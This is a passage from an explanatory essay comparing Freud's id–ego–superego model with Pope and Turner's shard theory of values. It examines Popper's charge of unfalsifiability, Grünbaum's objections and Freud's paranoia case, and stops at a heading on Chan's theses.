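# Freud's Structural Model, the Charge of Unfalsifiability, and Shard Theory

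## What Freud's structural model and shard theory claim

Sigmund Freud's structural model divides the mind into the id, the ego and the superego. Freud, the Viennese physician who founded psychoanalysis, presented it in *The Ego and the Id* (1923) and explained it again for general readers in *The Anatomy of the Mental Personality* (1933), the 31st lecture in his introductory series. He tried to explain neurotic symptoms, guilt and much ordinary behavior as the result of conflict between them.

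Shard theory is a much younger account of where motives come from. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, published it in 2022. They hold that a person's values are a large collection of separate influences on decisions, which they call shards. Past reward built up each shard, and particular situations activate it. Both men work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. They expect much the same account to hold for artificial neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which actions followed by reward become more likely.

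Both theories explain a person's behavior by several conflicting influences, which the person is often unaware of. The philosopher Karl Popper objected that no behavior could contradict Freud's theory. Whether the same objection applies to shard theory depends on what each theory claims in detail.

### Id, ego and superego

Freud divided the mind into three parts because his older division, based on awareness, had stopped working for him. In that division, thoughts were conscious, preconscious (out of mind but easy to recall, like a friend's phone number), or unconscious (kept out of mind by a force). For years he also used "the unconscious" to mean a region of the mind that held forbidden wishes, and he described the ego as the part that kept them there.

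His patients upset this picture. An analyst asks a patient to report whatever comes to mind, and at certain points the patient dries up or wanders off the subject. Freud called this resistance, and took it to mean that the talk had come close to something forbidden. But when he told patients so, they replied that they had noticed no reluctance at all, only that nothing much occurred to them. Where does a reluctance like that come from? The forbidden wish can't be its source, since on Freud's view the wish pushes toward awareness. It had to come from the ego, and since the patient knew nothing of it, part of the ego was itself unconscious. "Unconscious" could then no longer serve as the name of a region opposed to the ego. Freud kept the word as a description of mental processes and, at the suggestion of the physician Georg Groddeck, renamed the region the id. (The German is plainer than the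 English. *Freud Resources*, an online collection of passages, gives the original *das Es*, "the it", and quotes Bruno Bettelheim, who writes of "the I" and "the it".)

The id takes up the body's needs, which Freud calls instincts, and presses for their immediate satisfaction, whatever the danger. He calls this the pleasure principle. Freud admits that the rest of his description is mostly negative. The id has no organization, no single will and no morality. Contradictory wishes coexist in it, and a wish from early childhood keeps its force for decades. In *The Ego and the Id* he sorts the instincts into two classes. Eros covers sexuality and self-preservation. The death instinct tends to return living matter to an inanimate state. Freud argues for it mostly on theoretical grounds and finds its visible sign in sadism. He also thinks that the id is literally inherited, and that experiences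 many individuals repeat over many generations end up in the ids of their descendants.

The ego begins as the part of the id that borders on the outside world through the senses, and contact with that world changes it. It perceives, remembers, checks whether what comes to mind is really there, and controls the muscles. Its control of the muscles allows thought to come between a wish and an act. A hungry man who smells bread from a bakery joins the queue and pays, so he gets the bread later but without a fight. Freud calls this the reality principle. The energy for all of the ego's work comes from the id. Freud's best-known comparison is of the ego to a rider on a stronger horse, who all too often can only steer the horse where it was already going.

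The superego forms last. According to Freud, a small child has no conscience, so the parents act as one by showing love and threatening to withdraw it. During the Oedipus complex, the child desires one parent and sees the other as a rival (Freud mainly describes boys). The child has to give up this desire and makes up for the loss through identification, which means becoming like someone in place of having them. This identification leaves behind the superego, as a part of the ego. The superego requires the child to be like the parent but forbids some things that only the parent may do. From then on, the person carries the parents' authority within himself as self-observation, conscience and an ideal he measures himself against. Critics had complained that psychoanalysis left no room for a higher nature in human beings. In a passage that *Freud Resources* reproduces, Freud answers that the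 superego is this higher nature, and that we took it in from our parents when we were little.

Freud got the idea of the superego from mental illness. Some patients have the delusion that strangers watch them and comment on everything they do, even getting dressed to go out. Freud suggested that they might be partly right. Perhaps everyone has an observing agency in the mind, and the illness had only split it off and moved it into the outside world. Melancholia, a severe depression, also looked to Freud like one part of the mind mistreating another. During an attack, the patient torments himself with reproaches over things he did long ago and thought little of at the time, and some months later the reproaches stop.

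Freud holds that a strict upbringing can produce a strict superego, but he also reports that people with mild and kindly parents may have a merciless one, which he calls contrary to expectation. He offers two explanations. Children model the superego on their parents' superegos rather than on how their parents behave, so moral standards pass down the generations with little change. The superego also draws its energy from the id, including the death instinct, so its harshness need not match anything a parent did.

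Freud warned against picturing sharp borders between the id, ego and superego. He compared them instead to areas of color in a modern painting, which shade into each other, and thought that how separate they are probably varies a good deal from person to person.

### Anxiety and the defenses

The conflict falls on the ego. *The Ego and the Id* describes it as a poor creature with three masters: the outside world, the id and the superego. Freud assigns a kind of anxiety to each. A cashier who is tempted to empty the till may feel realistic anxiety about the police. She may feel moral anxiety, which is guilt, before she has taken any money. Or she may feel neurotic anxiety, a dread at work that she can't connect with anything because she is frightened by an impulse she doesn't know she has.

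Freud first held that repression causes anxiety, because when the ego blocks a sexual impulse, the blocked energy turns into anxiety. By 1933 he had reversed this and held that anxiety causes repression. In this later account, an impulse rises from the id, and satisfying it would bring back one of the dangers of childhood, such as punishment or the loss of a parent's love. The ego tries out the satisfaction in thought on a small scale, which calls up a little of the old distress. This distress acts as a signal. Because the whole mental apparatus avoids unpleasure, the signal is enough to turn the apparatus against the impulse, which then goes no further. Freud conceded that he was using the language of ordinary thinking to describe a process between quantities of energy in a medium nobody can picture.

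Freud thought that a blocked impulse probably doesn't always have the same outcome. It may persist in the id unchanged, under constant pressure from the ego, or its energy may move permanently into other channels, or it may join with the force opposing it to make a symptom. His example of a symptom is agoraphobia. Suppose that meeting people in the street stirs up temptations in a man, and that he fears the temptations without knowing it. He comes to fear the street instead, which is a kind of gain for him because he can stay away from the street but can't escape his own wish.

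A defense mechanism is an unconscious operation that keeps an unacceptable wish from awareness or changes its form. Repression, the basic defense, pushes a wish or memory out of awareness and keeps it out, which takes continuing effort. For example, a woman who quarreled bitterly with her sister on the day of their father's funeral may remember the flowers, the weather and the food but sincerely deny that they quarreled.

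In reaction formation, the ego develops the attitude opposite to the wish, and the change can last for life and become part of a person's character. For example, a boy who resents his newborn sister becomes her most anxious protector and checks several times a night that she is still breathing. Sublimation, by contrast, gives the impulse's energy an outlet by directing it toward a new aim and object that society values. Someone with a strong urge to fight, for instance, makes a career of cross-examining witnesses.

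Resistance is the force behind repression, observed when someone tries to bring the repressed material back. It also occurs outside analysis. For example, a man may remember that the car needs washing whenever his wife asks about his years at boarding school, and believe that he is thinking only of the car. He may feel some discomfort as the subject approaches, or none. Freud takes the drift away from the subject as sufficient evidence of resistance, and he says that the whole theory of psychoanalysis rests on observing resistance. Treatment aims to overcome it so that the ego gains control over material that had been part of the id.

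### How a shard forms

Pope and Turner ask how a brain comes to want particular things in the world, such as a friend's company or a carton of juice. Freud mostly answered this question with instincts and the family. Their interest is partly practical. Human learning is the only known learning process that regularly produces agents who care about each other, so anyone who hopes to build AI systems that care about people has reason to study it. AXRP (2023), a podcast on alignment research, introduces shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common. *Shard Theory*, an overview from a training program for alignment researchers, describes it as a research program that relates the rewards a learner receives to the values it ends up with, in both people and trained models.

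They make three assumptions about the brain, and consider all of them fairly mainstream.

Genes may settle the cortex's large-scale layout, such as where the optic nerve leads, but most of its fine wiring starts out more or less random and takes shape through learning. Pope and Turner conclude that genes can't directly attach a value to learned concepts, because they have no direct access to them. If a child has to learn the concept of death, and the concept ends up in different neurons in each brain, then genes can't contain a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes the child afraid of them. The same goes for friendship, text messages and nearly everything else that adults care about.

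Their second assumption is that the brain does self-supervised learning, meaning that it constantly predicts what it will sense and think next, compares the prediction with what happens, and adjusts. Nobody has to supply the right answers. In this way a child gradually acquires a world model, an internal picture of what is around her and what leads to what.

Third, the brain does reinforcement learning. Genes do directly specify a fairly simple reward system in the brainstem and midbrain, which responds to crude signals such as the taste of sugar. When reward arrives, the brain strengthens the thoughts and routines that led up to it, making them more likely in similar contexts. Choosing which thoughts and routines to strengthen is called credit assignment, and Pope and Turner leave open exactly which algorithm the brain uses for it.

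Their main illustration is a baby with a pouch of apple juice. They offer it as speculation about the mechanism and don't claim that the details are right. Suppose that genes specify a circuit that produces reward when the taste buds detect sugar and the child is hungry. The baby happens to grab a pouch and takes a sip, which triggers the reward, and credit assignment strengthens whatever in her brain produced the grab. After some repetitions, she has a reflex to move her arm toward a juice pouch when one is in the middle of her visual field. She can't yet look for juice, and a pouch behind her back doesn't affect what she does, because nothing in her brain represents things she doesn't see.

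That changes once she has even a rough model of the room, because her brain can then represent juice behind her. One day she turns round, the pouch comes into view, the old reflex fires, and she drinks. Because turning round came before the reward, credit assignment strengthens that action too, in particular when her model of the room has juice in that spot. This links the reflex to her world model. After many such episodes, she has a family of connected tendencies that steer her toward juice in different situations, and this family is the juice-shard.

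A shard is a set of computations that similar past rewards have built up and that certain contexts activate. The grab reflex is a subshard, one component of a shard. By "context" Pope and Turner mean the inputs that reach a given circuit in the brain, so thinking of juice in an empty room can also activate the juice-shard, though they expect activation to be strongest in situations like those in which the rewards came. They use "value" just as broadly, for any influence on decisions that depends on context, and accept the odd consequence that liking donuts counts as a value. CHAI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile sets off reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke, which over time builds a friendship shard.

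Meanwhile the baby has grown other shards, perhaps one concerned with a friendly adult on the far side of the room. If she kept turning back and forth between the juice and the adult, she would get neither, and Pope and Turner suppose that reinforcement weeds out such dithering. By now she can also plan a little, since she can predict what her movements will bring about. Pope and Turner describe the choice between plans metaphorically, as bidding. An active shard raises the chance of plans that, according to the world model, lead to the sort of thing the shard formed around, and may lower the chance of plans that don't. They say that the resulting plan must "somehow" hang together, but give no rule for adding up the bids.

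Pope and Turner stress that the juice-shard bids for juice, not for reward, although reward created it. Credit assignment strengthened a chain of computations about pouches, arms and the layout of the room. That chain included no thought like "do whatever sets off my sugar circuit", so no such thought was strengthened. If a juice-loving adult is offered a wire in the brain that stimulates the reward circuit directly, her world model will correctly predict a future with less juice, and the juice-shard will bid against the wire. Pope and Turner take this to be one reason why most people recoil from such an offer, though they allow that some people may also grow shards for pleasure itself.

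Shard theory's proponents think most shards pursue goals only in the sense that a thermostat or a bacterium does, and that none has its own world model, so a shard is not a little person. Some shards are simple reflexes. Others involve planning and can influence which shards become active later. Their example is a shopper who takes the long way round a supermarket to avoid the sweets aisle. The detour makes sense if seeing sweets would activate a sweets-shard that is currently weak, and if his other shards can bid for a route that avoids the sight. It would be strange for someone with one fixed set of preferences, since he could walk past the sweets without buying any. This is where shard theory comes closest to Freud's defenses, because one influence on behavior keeps another from taking effect, though the shopper may be fully aware of what he is doing.

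Pope and Turner acknowledge that they don't explain how people change their values by reflecting on moral philosophy, or how people pick up values by imitation and from the surrounding culture. They also don't know how the brain works out the penalty when someone remembers an embarrassing text message the next morning, given that genes can't contain anything about text messages.

### The two theories side by side

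| | Structural model | Shard theory |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | Three | No fixed number |
| Where the parts come from | Inheritance (id), contact with the outside world (ego), identification with parents (superego) | Past reward, acting on a brain or network whose fine wiring starts out mostly random |
| The same in everyone? | Yes, though their strength and separation vary | No. Each learner's history decides, though similar histories should produce similar shards |
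| How conflicts end | The ego mediates, by delay, compromise and defense | Active shards bid for and against plans |
| Where to look for a part | Dreams, slips of the tongue, symptoms and gaps in a patient's talk; Freud names no place in the brain | Circuits in the brain, or the internal workings of a trained network |

The first and third rows matter most for whether behavior could contradict either theory. Freud gives every patient the same three parts and specifies in advance what each one seeks. If a man gives ten dollars to a beggar and throws away a charity's letter on the same afternoon, a Freudian has to explain both acts with the id, the ego and the superego. The defenses allow many different explanations, but they don't add new parts. A shard theorist can say that the man has a shard for helping people he can see, and that a letter activates it only weakly. If he then walks past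 the next beggar, the theorist can say that perhaps the context differed in some way that affected the shard, or that another shard, about getting home on time, outweighed it. The definition doesn't limit how many shards a person may have or how finely their contexts may divide, and context means the state of the man's mind, which an onlooker can't see.

In this respect shard theory has more freedom to fit behavior than Freud's model, and the lack of an agreed procedure for identifying a shard adds to that freedom. But the theory also limits this freedom by requiring every shard to have a history of reward behind it, so naming a shard also makes a claim about the past. That claim is very hard to check in an adult human, since nobody kept a record of rewards such as smiles and sips of juice and what followed them. With an artificial network, researchers choose the rewards, can record the whole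 of training, and can look inside the network for the shard.

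## Popper's argument that no behavior could contradict Freud, and the replies

In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) dates his doubts about Freud to the summer of 1919, when he was about seventeen and living in Vienna. He gave the text as a lecture at Cambridge in 1953 and later reprinted it as the first chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*. In 1919 he and his fellow students were arguing about Einstein's theory of relativity, Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and the psychology of Alfred Adler, who explained much of human behavior by feelings of inferiority. Popper's friends were impressed by how much Marx, Freud and Adler could explain. Once they had learned one of these theories, they saw confirmations of it everywhere. They could even explain other people's failure to see the confirmations as the result of class interest or of repressions that no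 analyst had yet treated.

Popper did social work with children in clinics that Adler had set up in working-class districts. He once told Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to him to fit Adler's theory well. Adler easily explained the case by inferiority feelings, although he had never seen the child. Popper, slightly shocked, asked how he could be so sure. Adler cited his thousandfold experience, and Popper replied that with this case his experience had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. Popper suspected that Adler had also interpreted the earlier cases in the light of the theory, then counted each as further confirmation. If so, the thousand cases showed only that Adler could interpret a case by his theory.

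Popper couldn't think of any human behavior that he couldn't interpret with either Freud's theory or Adler's. He gave the example of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can say that the first man suffers from repression, perhaps of some part of his Oedipus complex, and that the second has achieved sublimation. An Adlerian can say that both men feel inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper's friends considered this ability to fit every case the best argument for the theories, but he came to consider it their weakness.

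Einstein had taken a risk that Freud and Adler had not. His theory implied that the sun's gravity bends light, so a star whose light passes close to the sun should appear slightly farther from the sun than usual. The sun's glare normally hides such stars, but astronomers can photograph them during an eclipse and compare the picture with one of the same stars at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919 and found the shift. If the photographs had shown no shift, Einstein's theory would have been wrong.

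Popper concluded from this contrast that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some conceivable observation would contradict it. He wrote that every good scientific theory is a prohibition, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of the conservation of energy, which one can restate as the claim that there are no perpetual motion machines. Popper held that confirmations are easy to find for nearly any theory and should count only when they come from a risky prediction, one that would probably have failed if the theory were false.

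In the lecture, Popper accuses the Marxists, but not Freud, of explaining away failed predictions. He says they predicted what the coming revolution would be like, turned out to be wrong, and then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed. This is an ad hoc rescue, a change that saves a theory from a contrary result and yields no new test. Freud's and Adler's theories, on his account, had never ruled anything out in the first place. He writes that "Freud's epic of the Ego, the Super-ego, and the Id" does not have a much stronger claim to be science than Homer's stories about Olympus. In a footnote, he asks analysts what a patient could do that would convince them that psychoanalysis itself, and not just one diagnosis, had been refuted. He doubts that they have ever discussed this, and thinks that a concept like ambivalence, by which a patient can love and hate the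 same person, would make it hard for them to agree on an answer.

Despite the comparison with Homer, Popper didn't doubt that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly, and he thought their ideas might one day play a part in a testable psychology. He thought nearly all scientific theories began as myths. For example, the Greek philosopher Parmenides described the universe as an unchanging block in which nothing ever happens, and Popper saw the same block, with one more dimension, in Einstein's physics. He denied only that analysts could already cite their clinical observations as support for Freud's and Adler's theories.

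### What vagueness costs a theory

A little probability theory makes Popper's complaint about Adler precise. He wouldn't have put it in those terms, because he held that science doesn't use induction, the reasoning by which observations support a general claim.

Let T be a theory and E some outcome, such as a bystander's jumping in after a drowning child. P(T) is the probability that someone gives to T before learning what happened, and P(T|E) is the probability that she gives it once she learns that E did. Since T is true either together with E or together with its opposite,

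P(T) = P(T|E)P(E) + P(T|not-E)P(not-E).

The weights P(E) and P(not-E) add up to 1, so P(T) is an average of P(T|E) and P(T|not-E) and can't be lower than both. Therefore, if E would make T more probable, not-E must make it less probable, as long as neither was certain beforehand. For example, if she gives T a probability of 0.4, thinks E as likely as not, and would go up to 0.5 on learning E, then she must go down to 0.3 on learning not-E. The two changes needn't be the same size. If she is 90 percent sure of E, and learning E would raise her probability for T only from 0.4 to 0.42, then learning not-E would lower it to 0.22.

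Most people near the water neither drown a child nor save one, so the two acts aren't opposites in this strict sense. Both could support Freud, as long as something else, such as walking past, would count against him. The formula does rule out the claim by Popper's friends that whatever happened confirmed the theory. If an analyst would have counted every possible outcome as support, the actual outcome didn't support the theory.

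A theory that predicts nothing can also lose ground even if no fact contradicts it. Say a child falls into a canal in front of a man who can swim. One theory is so vague that someone using it can only give a rescue a probability of 0.5, while a more definite rival puts it at 0.9. If the man jumps in, the evidence favors the rival by a factor of only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. But if ten men in ten independent accidents all jump in, the factor is 1.8^10, or about 357. Someone who started out thinking the vague theory a hundred times as probable as the rival should now think the rival between three and four times as probable, even though the vague theory's supporters can explain every rescue.

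The rival earned this by taking a risk. Each man who walks on favors the vague theory by 0.5/0.1, or 5, and if seven men had jumped in and three had not, the vague theory would have come out ahead by a factor of about two. (A theory that really asserted a probability of 0.5 would also be taking a risk, because ten rescues out of ten would then be embarrassing. Freud gave no such number, and 0.5 here stands for having nothing to go on.)

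Vagueness hurts a theory only when someone has proposed a definite alternative. If the Adlerian, like the Freudian, has to call each rescue as likely as not, then no number of rescues favors either of them. Einstein's theory did have definite alternatives. According to Popper, everyone before Einstein would have expected no shift in the stars, though he adds in a footnote that classical physics gives about half of Einstein's figure if one assumes that light behaves like a stream of projectiles. In the example of the two men at the water, Freud's rival is Adler, whose theory was no more definite than Freud's. So part of the trouble was the state of psychology in 1919, when neither theory predicted how often people would jump in.

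### Grünbaum's objections

Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, began writing about psychoanalysis in the 1970s because he distrusted what Popper had said about it. Von Eckardt (1983), in *Adolf Grünbaum*, sets out Grünbaum's objections to Popper's example of the two men. Some people do kill children and others die saving them, so a good psychology ought to be able to explain both. Popper also made the example up, when he should have taken one from Freud's writings. And one example can't show that no observation could refute the theory. Popper was in a particularly poor position to generalize from it, since he rejected arguments from instances to general conclusions.

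Grünbaum's other, deeper objection to the example is that Popper never showed that Freud's theory gives people more freedom than physics does to invent the facts an explanation needs. A Freudian can explain both men only by supposing that one has repressed something and the other has sublimated it. Physicists also need facts about the particular case. They can't predict where a planet will be next year without knowing where it is now and how fast it is moving.

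That is fair as a criticism of the lecture, but astronomers can measure a planet's position without waiting to see where it goes next. If an analyst could tell from a man's dreams, before any accident, that he had sublimated his aggression, the analyst could use Freud's theory to predict what the man would do at the canal. If the analyst learns of the sublimation only from the rescue, the probability he could have given the rescue beforehand is still 0.5.

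Other philosophers had objected that Popper was looking at too little behavior at once. Von Eckardt reports that Wesley Salmon made this point in 1959. Unconscious hostility toward a father may appear as rudeness or as excessive politeness, for example, so no single act disproves it, but a whole pattern of behavior still might. John Hospers added that the list of possible signs is finite, and that if a man showed none of them, analysts would have to conclude that he had no Oedipus complex. This test works only if someone writes the list in advance, and Ernest Nagel, also in 1959, doubted that anyone could. He found Freud's formulations too loose and metaphorical for anyone to deduce what followed from them before seeing the evidence.

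Popper's rule also has problems in physics. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experimenter never tests a hypothesis alone, because she also relies on her instruments and on other theories. When a prediction fails, she learns only that the hypothesis or something else she relied on is wrong. The philosopher Imre Lakatos concluded that some of the most admired scientific theories don't rule out any observation. Popper knew about the difficulty and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allowed that in practice one contrary observation is never enough to refute a theory. Grünbaum calls a theory falsifiable if evidence can refute it for the ordinary purposes of science, on assumptions that may later need revision, and he thinks Freud's theory clearly meets that standard.

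Grünbaum also had two complaints about Popper's reasoning as a whole, which he repeated in a talk at Pittsburgh. According to the Center for Philosophy of Science's *Psychoanalysis and Psychonoxious Psychobabble* (2006), his colleague John Norton's account of the talk, Grünbaum was astonished that Popper had declared the theory unfalsifiable merely because he couldn't think of a way to falsify it. He also called Popper incoherent for complaining that analysts protect their theory with ad hoc hypotheses, since a theory that nothing can refute doesn't need protecting.

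The complaint about imagination is a good one, because Popper's evidence was that he could think of no counterexample. He doesn't seem to have changed his mind. Grünbaum's *The Degeneration of Popper's Theory of Demarcation* (1989) quotes him as writing in 1974 that Freud's theory "simply does not have potential falsifiers". The charge of incoherence doesn't apply to the 1953 lecture, where Popper calls Freud's theory unfalsifiable but accuses only Marxists of ad hoc rescue. It applies only where he makes both accusations against the same claim of Freud's.

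### The paranoia hypothesis

To show that Popper was wrong, Grünbaum needed at least one claim of Freud's that evidence could contradict. One of his examples is Freud's claim that unfavorable experiences in infancy, such as premature weaning, produce adults with an "oral" character, who are dependent, submissive and pessimistic. Researchers could test this claim. His favorite example is Freud's theory of paranoia, which here means delusions of persecution.

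Freud held that paranoia comes from repressed homosexuality. A man loves another man and can't accept it. Reaction formation turns his love into hatred, and projection, the defense of attributing one's own feeling to someone else, turns "I hate him" into "he hates me". Freud was the first to publish the hypothesis, in *Psycho-Analytic Notes on an Autobiographical Account of a Case of Paranoia* (1911), which analyzes the memoirs of a patient named Schreber. According to the editor's note, he had already described it in 1908 letters to his colleagues Carl Jung and Sándor Ferenczi, who confirmed it at his request.

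Grünbaum takes Freud to claim that repressed homosexuality is a necessary cause of paranoia, so no one becomes paranoid without it. Von Eckardt reports that this claim has consequences for whole populations. As a society's taboo on homosexuality weakens, fewer men should need to repress homosexual wishes, so fewer should become paranoid. Paranoia should also have been relatively rare in ancient societies that accepted homosexuality between men. Testing the first prediction in modern societies assumes that doctors have diagnosed paranoia in much the same way over several decades, and that a weaker taboo means less repression. But people can investigate both assumptions without first deciding whether Freud was right.

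Freud also worked out what the hypothesis implies for individual patients. He had observed that the imagined persecutor is someone the patient loves or used to love. If the love is homosexual, the persecutor should be the same sex as the patient. In a 1915 paper, reprinted in his *Collected Papers*, he describes a patient who seemed to contradict this.

A lawyer brought Freud a woman of thirty who had worked for many years in a large institution and lived alone with her widowed mother. She had never had a love affair until a man at her workplace persuaded her to visit his rooms during the day. While they were lying together, partly undressed, she heard a knock or a tick from the direction of a desk by a heavily curtained window. The man said it was probably a small clock. On the staircase afterwards, she passed two men whispering to each other, and one was carrying what looked like a wrapped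 box. By the time she got home, she had begun to suspect that the box was a camera, that its owner had been hiding behind the curtain and that the tick was the shutter. She accused her lover of arranging it all, and nothing he said or wrote could change her mind.

The persecutor was therefore a man, and nothing in her story pointed to an attachment to a woman. Freud writes that the case "emphatically contradicted" his theory and that the simplest thing would have been to abandon the theory. The alternative was to conclude that she was not deluded and that someone really had photographed her. He put off the decision and asked her to come back without the lawyer.

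At the second interview, she said that she had visited the man twice and had heard the noise on the second visit. The day after the first visit, he had come into her office and spoken in a low voice with her superintendent, an elderly woman who was fond of her and who, she said, had white hair like her mother's. She became convinced that he was telling the superintendent about the visit, and then that the two had been lovers for some time. When she confronted him, he talked her out of it, and some weeks later she went to his rooms again. Freud concluded that the superintendent stood for the mother and was the original persecutor, and that the patient's bond with her mother was the homosexual attachment he had been looking for. On this reading, the case no longer contradicted his theory.

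Grünbaum cites this paper as evidence that Freud's theory could fail a test and that Freud knew it. The first interview supports Grünbaum's reading, because Freud had a definite expectation, recognized that the patient contradicted it, and stated what would follow.

Freud's use of the second interview is more doubtful. He took a risk in asking the patient to return, because she might have mentioned no woman at all. But the risk was probably small, because most people who work in a large institution deal with some older woman, and he needed only one whom he could treat as a substitute for the mother. Suppose that he was certain to find such a woman if his hypothesis was true, and had an 80 percent chance if it was false. Then finding her favored the hypothesis by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25. He also had to interpret the superintendent as a persecutor, although by the patient's own account the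 superintendent treated her with affection, and both times the patient accused the man of treachery.

Freud also had to allow the delusion to pass from a woman to a man, which he admitted was unusual in paranoia. His hypothesis then rules out a woman who feels persecuted by a man only if no other woman preceded him in her delusion. Since Freud thought the patient's image of her mother from infancy was what counted, a determined analyst could probably always find one. He even suggested that there had been no noise, only a sensation of sexual arousal that she had projected into the room. He conceded that he couldn't vouch for the patient's account, and that without having met the man or continued the analysis he couldn't prove his reconstruction of what the two had said about the clock.

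Grünbaum believed that the hypothesis was refutable even allowing for an earlier female persecutor, and that the evidence had refuted it. In an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books in 1994, he pointed to openly homosexual people who are paranoid, though they are not repressing what Freud says they must be. He also pointed to patients whose persecutor is of the opposite sex and who never had an earlier persecutor of their own sex. If these reports are accurate, at least one of Freud's central claims is both falsifiable and false.

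The philosopher Thomas Nagel, who was defending Freud in the same exchange, readily gave up the hypothesis. He found it implausible on its face and had no doubt that Freud's writings were full of general claims just as false. He thought Freud's real contribution was a form of insight that extends the ordinary explanations people give of each other to thoughts and wishes they don't know they have. But if that insight is the core of Freud, refuting his general claims doesn't refute the core, which brings back Popper's complaint that nothing could. Nagel would judge each interpretation partly by whether it seems intuitively credible and more plausible than the alternatives. Grünbaum asked whose intuition should decide when rival schools of analysts find different interpretations credible.

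Grünbaum didn't think that showing Freud's theory to be falsifiable counted much in its favor. In a 2010 interview, Simply Charly's *Testing Freud*, he remarks that "the moon is made of green cheese" is falsifiable too. Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, discusses two nineteenth-century authors who maintained that the earth is a flat disc with the North Pole at its center. On such a disc, the southern tips of Africa and South America would be much farther apart than they are on a globe, so sailors could test the theory by making the crossing. The theory therefore passes Popper's test easily, but that doesn't make it more credible. Norton would judge a theory by how strongly the evidence supports it, and he treats unfalsifiability as at most a symptom that the support is weak or that somebody is avoiding a test.

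Grünbaum set the same standard, which Von Eckardt illustrates with the claim that drinking a lot of coffee daily for two weeks cures a cold. However many coffee drinkers recover in that time, their recoveries support the claim only if people with colds who drink no coffee do worse. As in the canal example, recovery has to be more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Grünbaum (1986), in *Précis of The Foundations of Psychoanalysis*, concludes that Popper misjudged the weaknesses of Freud's evidence, which are "more subtle" than untestability. He also concludes that good evidence would have to come from well-designed studies outside the analyst's office.

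### Does the structural model forbid anything?

Louis Sass (1998) replies that one testable claim is enough to show that Popper overstated his case, but doesn't make the rest of Freud's theory testable. He grants that the paranoia hypothesis may yield refutable predictions, but says that many of Freud's other claims clearly don't, and he calls Grünbaum's portrait of Freud one-sided. Sass is discussing the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who was more tolerant than Popper of ways of understanding people that no evidence can refute. Wittgenstein objected that Freud mistook his own way of understanding people for a set of factual discoveries.

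The paranoia hypothesis doesn't show that the theory of the id, the ego and the superego can be falsified. Freud published the hypothesis twelve years before *The Ego and the Id*, and it can be stated without mentioning the three parts of the mind, so a Freudian could drop it if it proved false and still keep all three.

Grünbaum's wider defense of Freud doesn't help the structural model much either. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had argued that psychoanalysis isn't a natural science, partly because Freud tied the structural model to movements of mental energy that nobody has measured or could observe. According to Von Eckardt, Grünbaum replied that Freud claimed scientific standing primarily for his clinical theory, which he inferred from observing his patients and himself, and not for his theory of mental energy. That may well be true of Freud, but it doesn't defend the idea that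 the superego draws energy from the id.

Some claims in the structural model rule out certain observations. If a small child has no conscience before taking in the parents' authority, two-year-olds shouldn't commonly feel guilty over things that no adult knows about. Freud's account of strict and mild parents is closer to Popper's example of the two men at the water, because it allows for a merciless superego after either kind of upbringing. Freud presumably expected a merciless superego less often after a mild upbringing, since he was surprised to find one there. If he had said how much less often, a survey could have tested his claim, provided that researchers could measure the strictness of a conscience without asking an analyst. Without that figure, he can explain a close match between the parents' strictness and the child's superego by identification, and a poor match by the energy of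 the id.

The same problem affects the defenses. Freud says a blocked impulse can have several outcomes but doesn't say which will happen in which person. Many people also can't forget painful experiences, though repression ought to remove the memories. According to the Center for Philosophy of Science, Freud's answer was that the defense sometimes works and sometimes doesn't. Grünbaum, who had insisted for decades that Freud's theory was testable, called this answer ad hoc and said it amounts to "repress except when we don't". Someone in the audience objected that most laws in biology have exceptions too. Grünbaum replied that Freud believed in strict causation and had set the standard himself. Exceptions to a biological law can also be acceptable if biologists know roughly how common they are, but Grünbaum had noted in his 1994 letter that nobody knew how often people forget painful experiences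 compared with how often they remember them.

Of Freud's claims, the division of the mind into three parts rules out the least. His older division, by awareness, had at least conflicted with his observation that patients were unaware of their own resistance. It is hard to think of a patient who could have shown him in the same way that the mind has two parts or four, especially since he drew no sharp borders between the parts. This may be another failure of imagination, like Popper's. But to predict from the structural model what a man will do at the canal, a Freudian would have to say beforehand which of the man's impulses the ego will repress and which it will sublimate, and Freud gave no rule for doing that.

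## What shard theory's written claims rule out

When Pope and Turner posted their account of human values on an internet forum, a newcomer asked whether it made any falsifiable, experimentally testable predictions, for example about biases or moral decisions. Popper had asked analysts much the same question in a footnote. Turner answered that the best way to falsify shard theory is through its assumptions. If the brain doesn't do reinforcement learning, the argument for shards fails. If evolution built specialized modules into the brain for most of what people value, shards probably explain little of it. He conceded that the theory doesn't rule out "wide swaths of values or actions", but thought it shouldn't, since people have a wide range of values.

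The concession is less serious than it sounds, because a theory of how people acquire values can't rule out values that people plainly have. Shard theory can still rule out combinations of a history and a value, since every shard requires past reward. For example, a child who has never experienced reward in connection with juice shouldn't have a juice-shard.

Turner explained why this is hard to use on people. A person's present shards depend sensitively on past rewards, and the effect of each reward depends on why the person believed it came, so an experimenter would have to know both the rewards and the beliefs. The theorist also has a lot of freedom to decide what counted as a reward. For example, if a boy badly wants coffee but has never tasted it, the theorist can suggest that adults once smiled at him for acting grown-up.

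Shard theory's assumptions are easier to test, but testing them is a weaker test of the theory. Pope and Turner consider their assumptions fairly mainstream, so many people would expect the brain to do reinforcement learning whether or not it contains shards. If someone thinks there is a 95 percent chance that it does even if shard theory is false, confirming it should multiply their odds on the theory by at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The assumption that genes can't attach values to learned concepts is a riskier prediction, and research on heredity bears on it. But if an assumption proved false, Pope and Turner would lose their argument for shards, and shards could still exist.

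### Chan's nine theses

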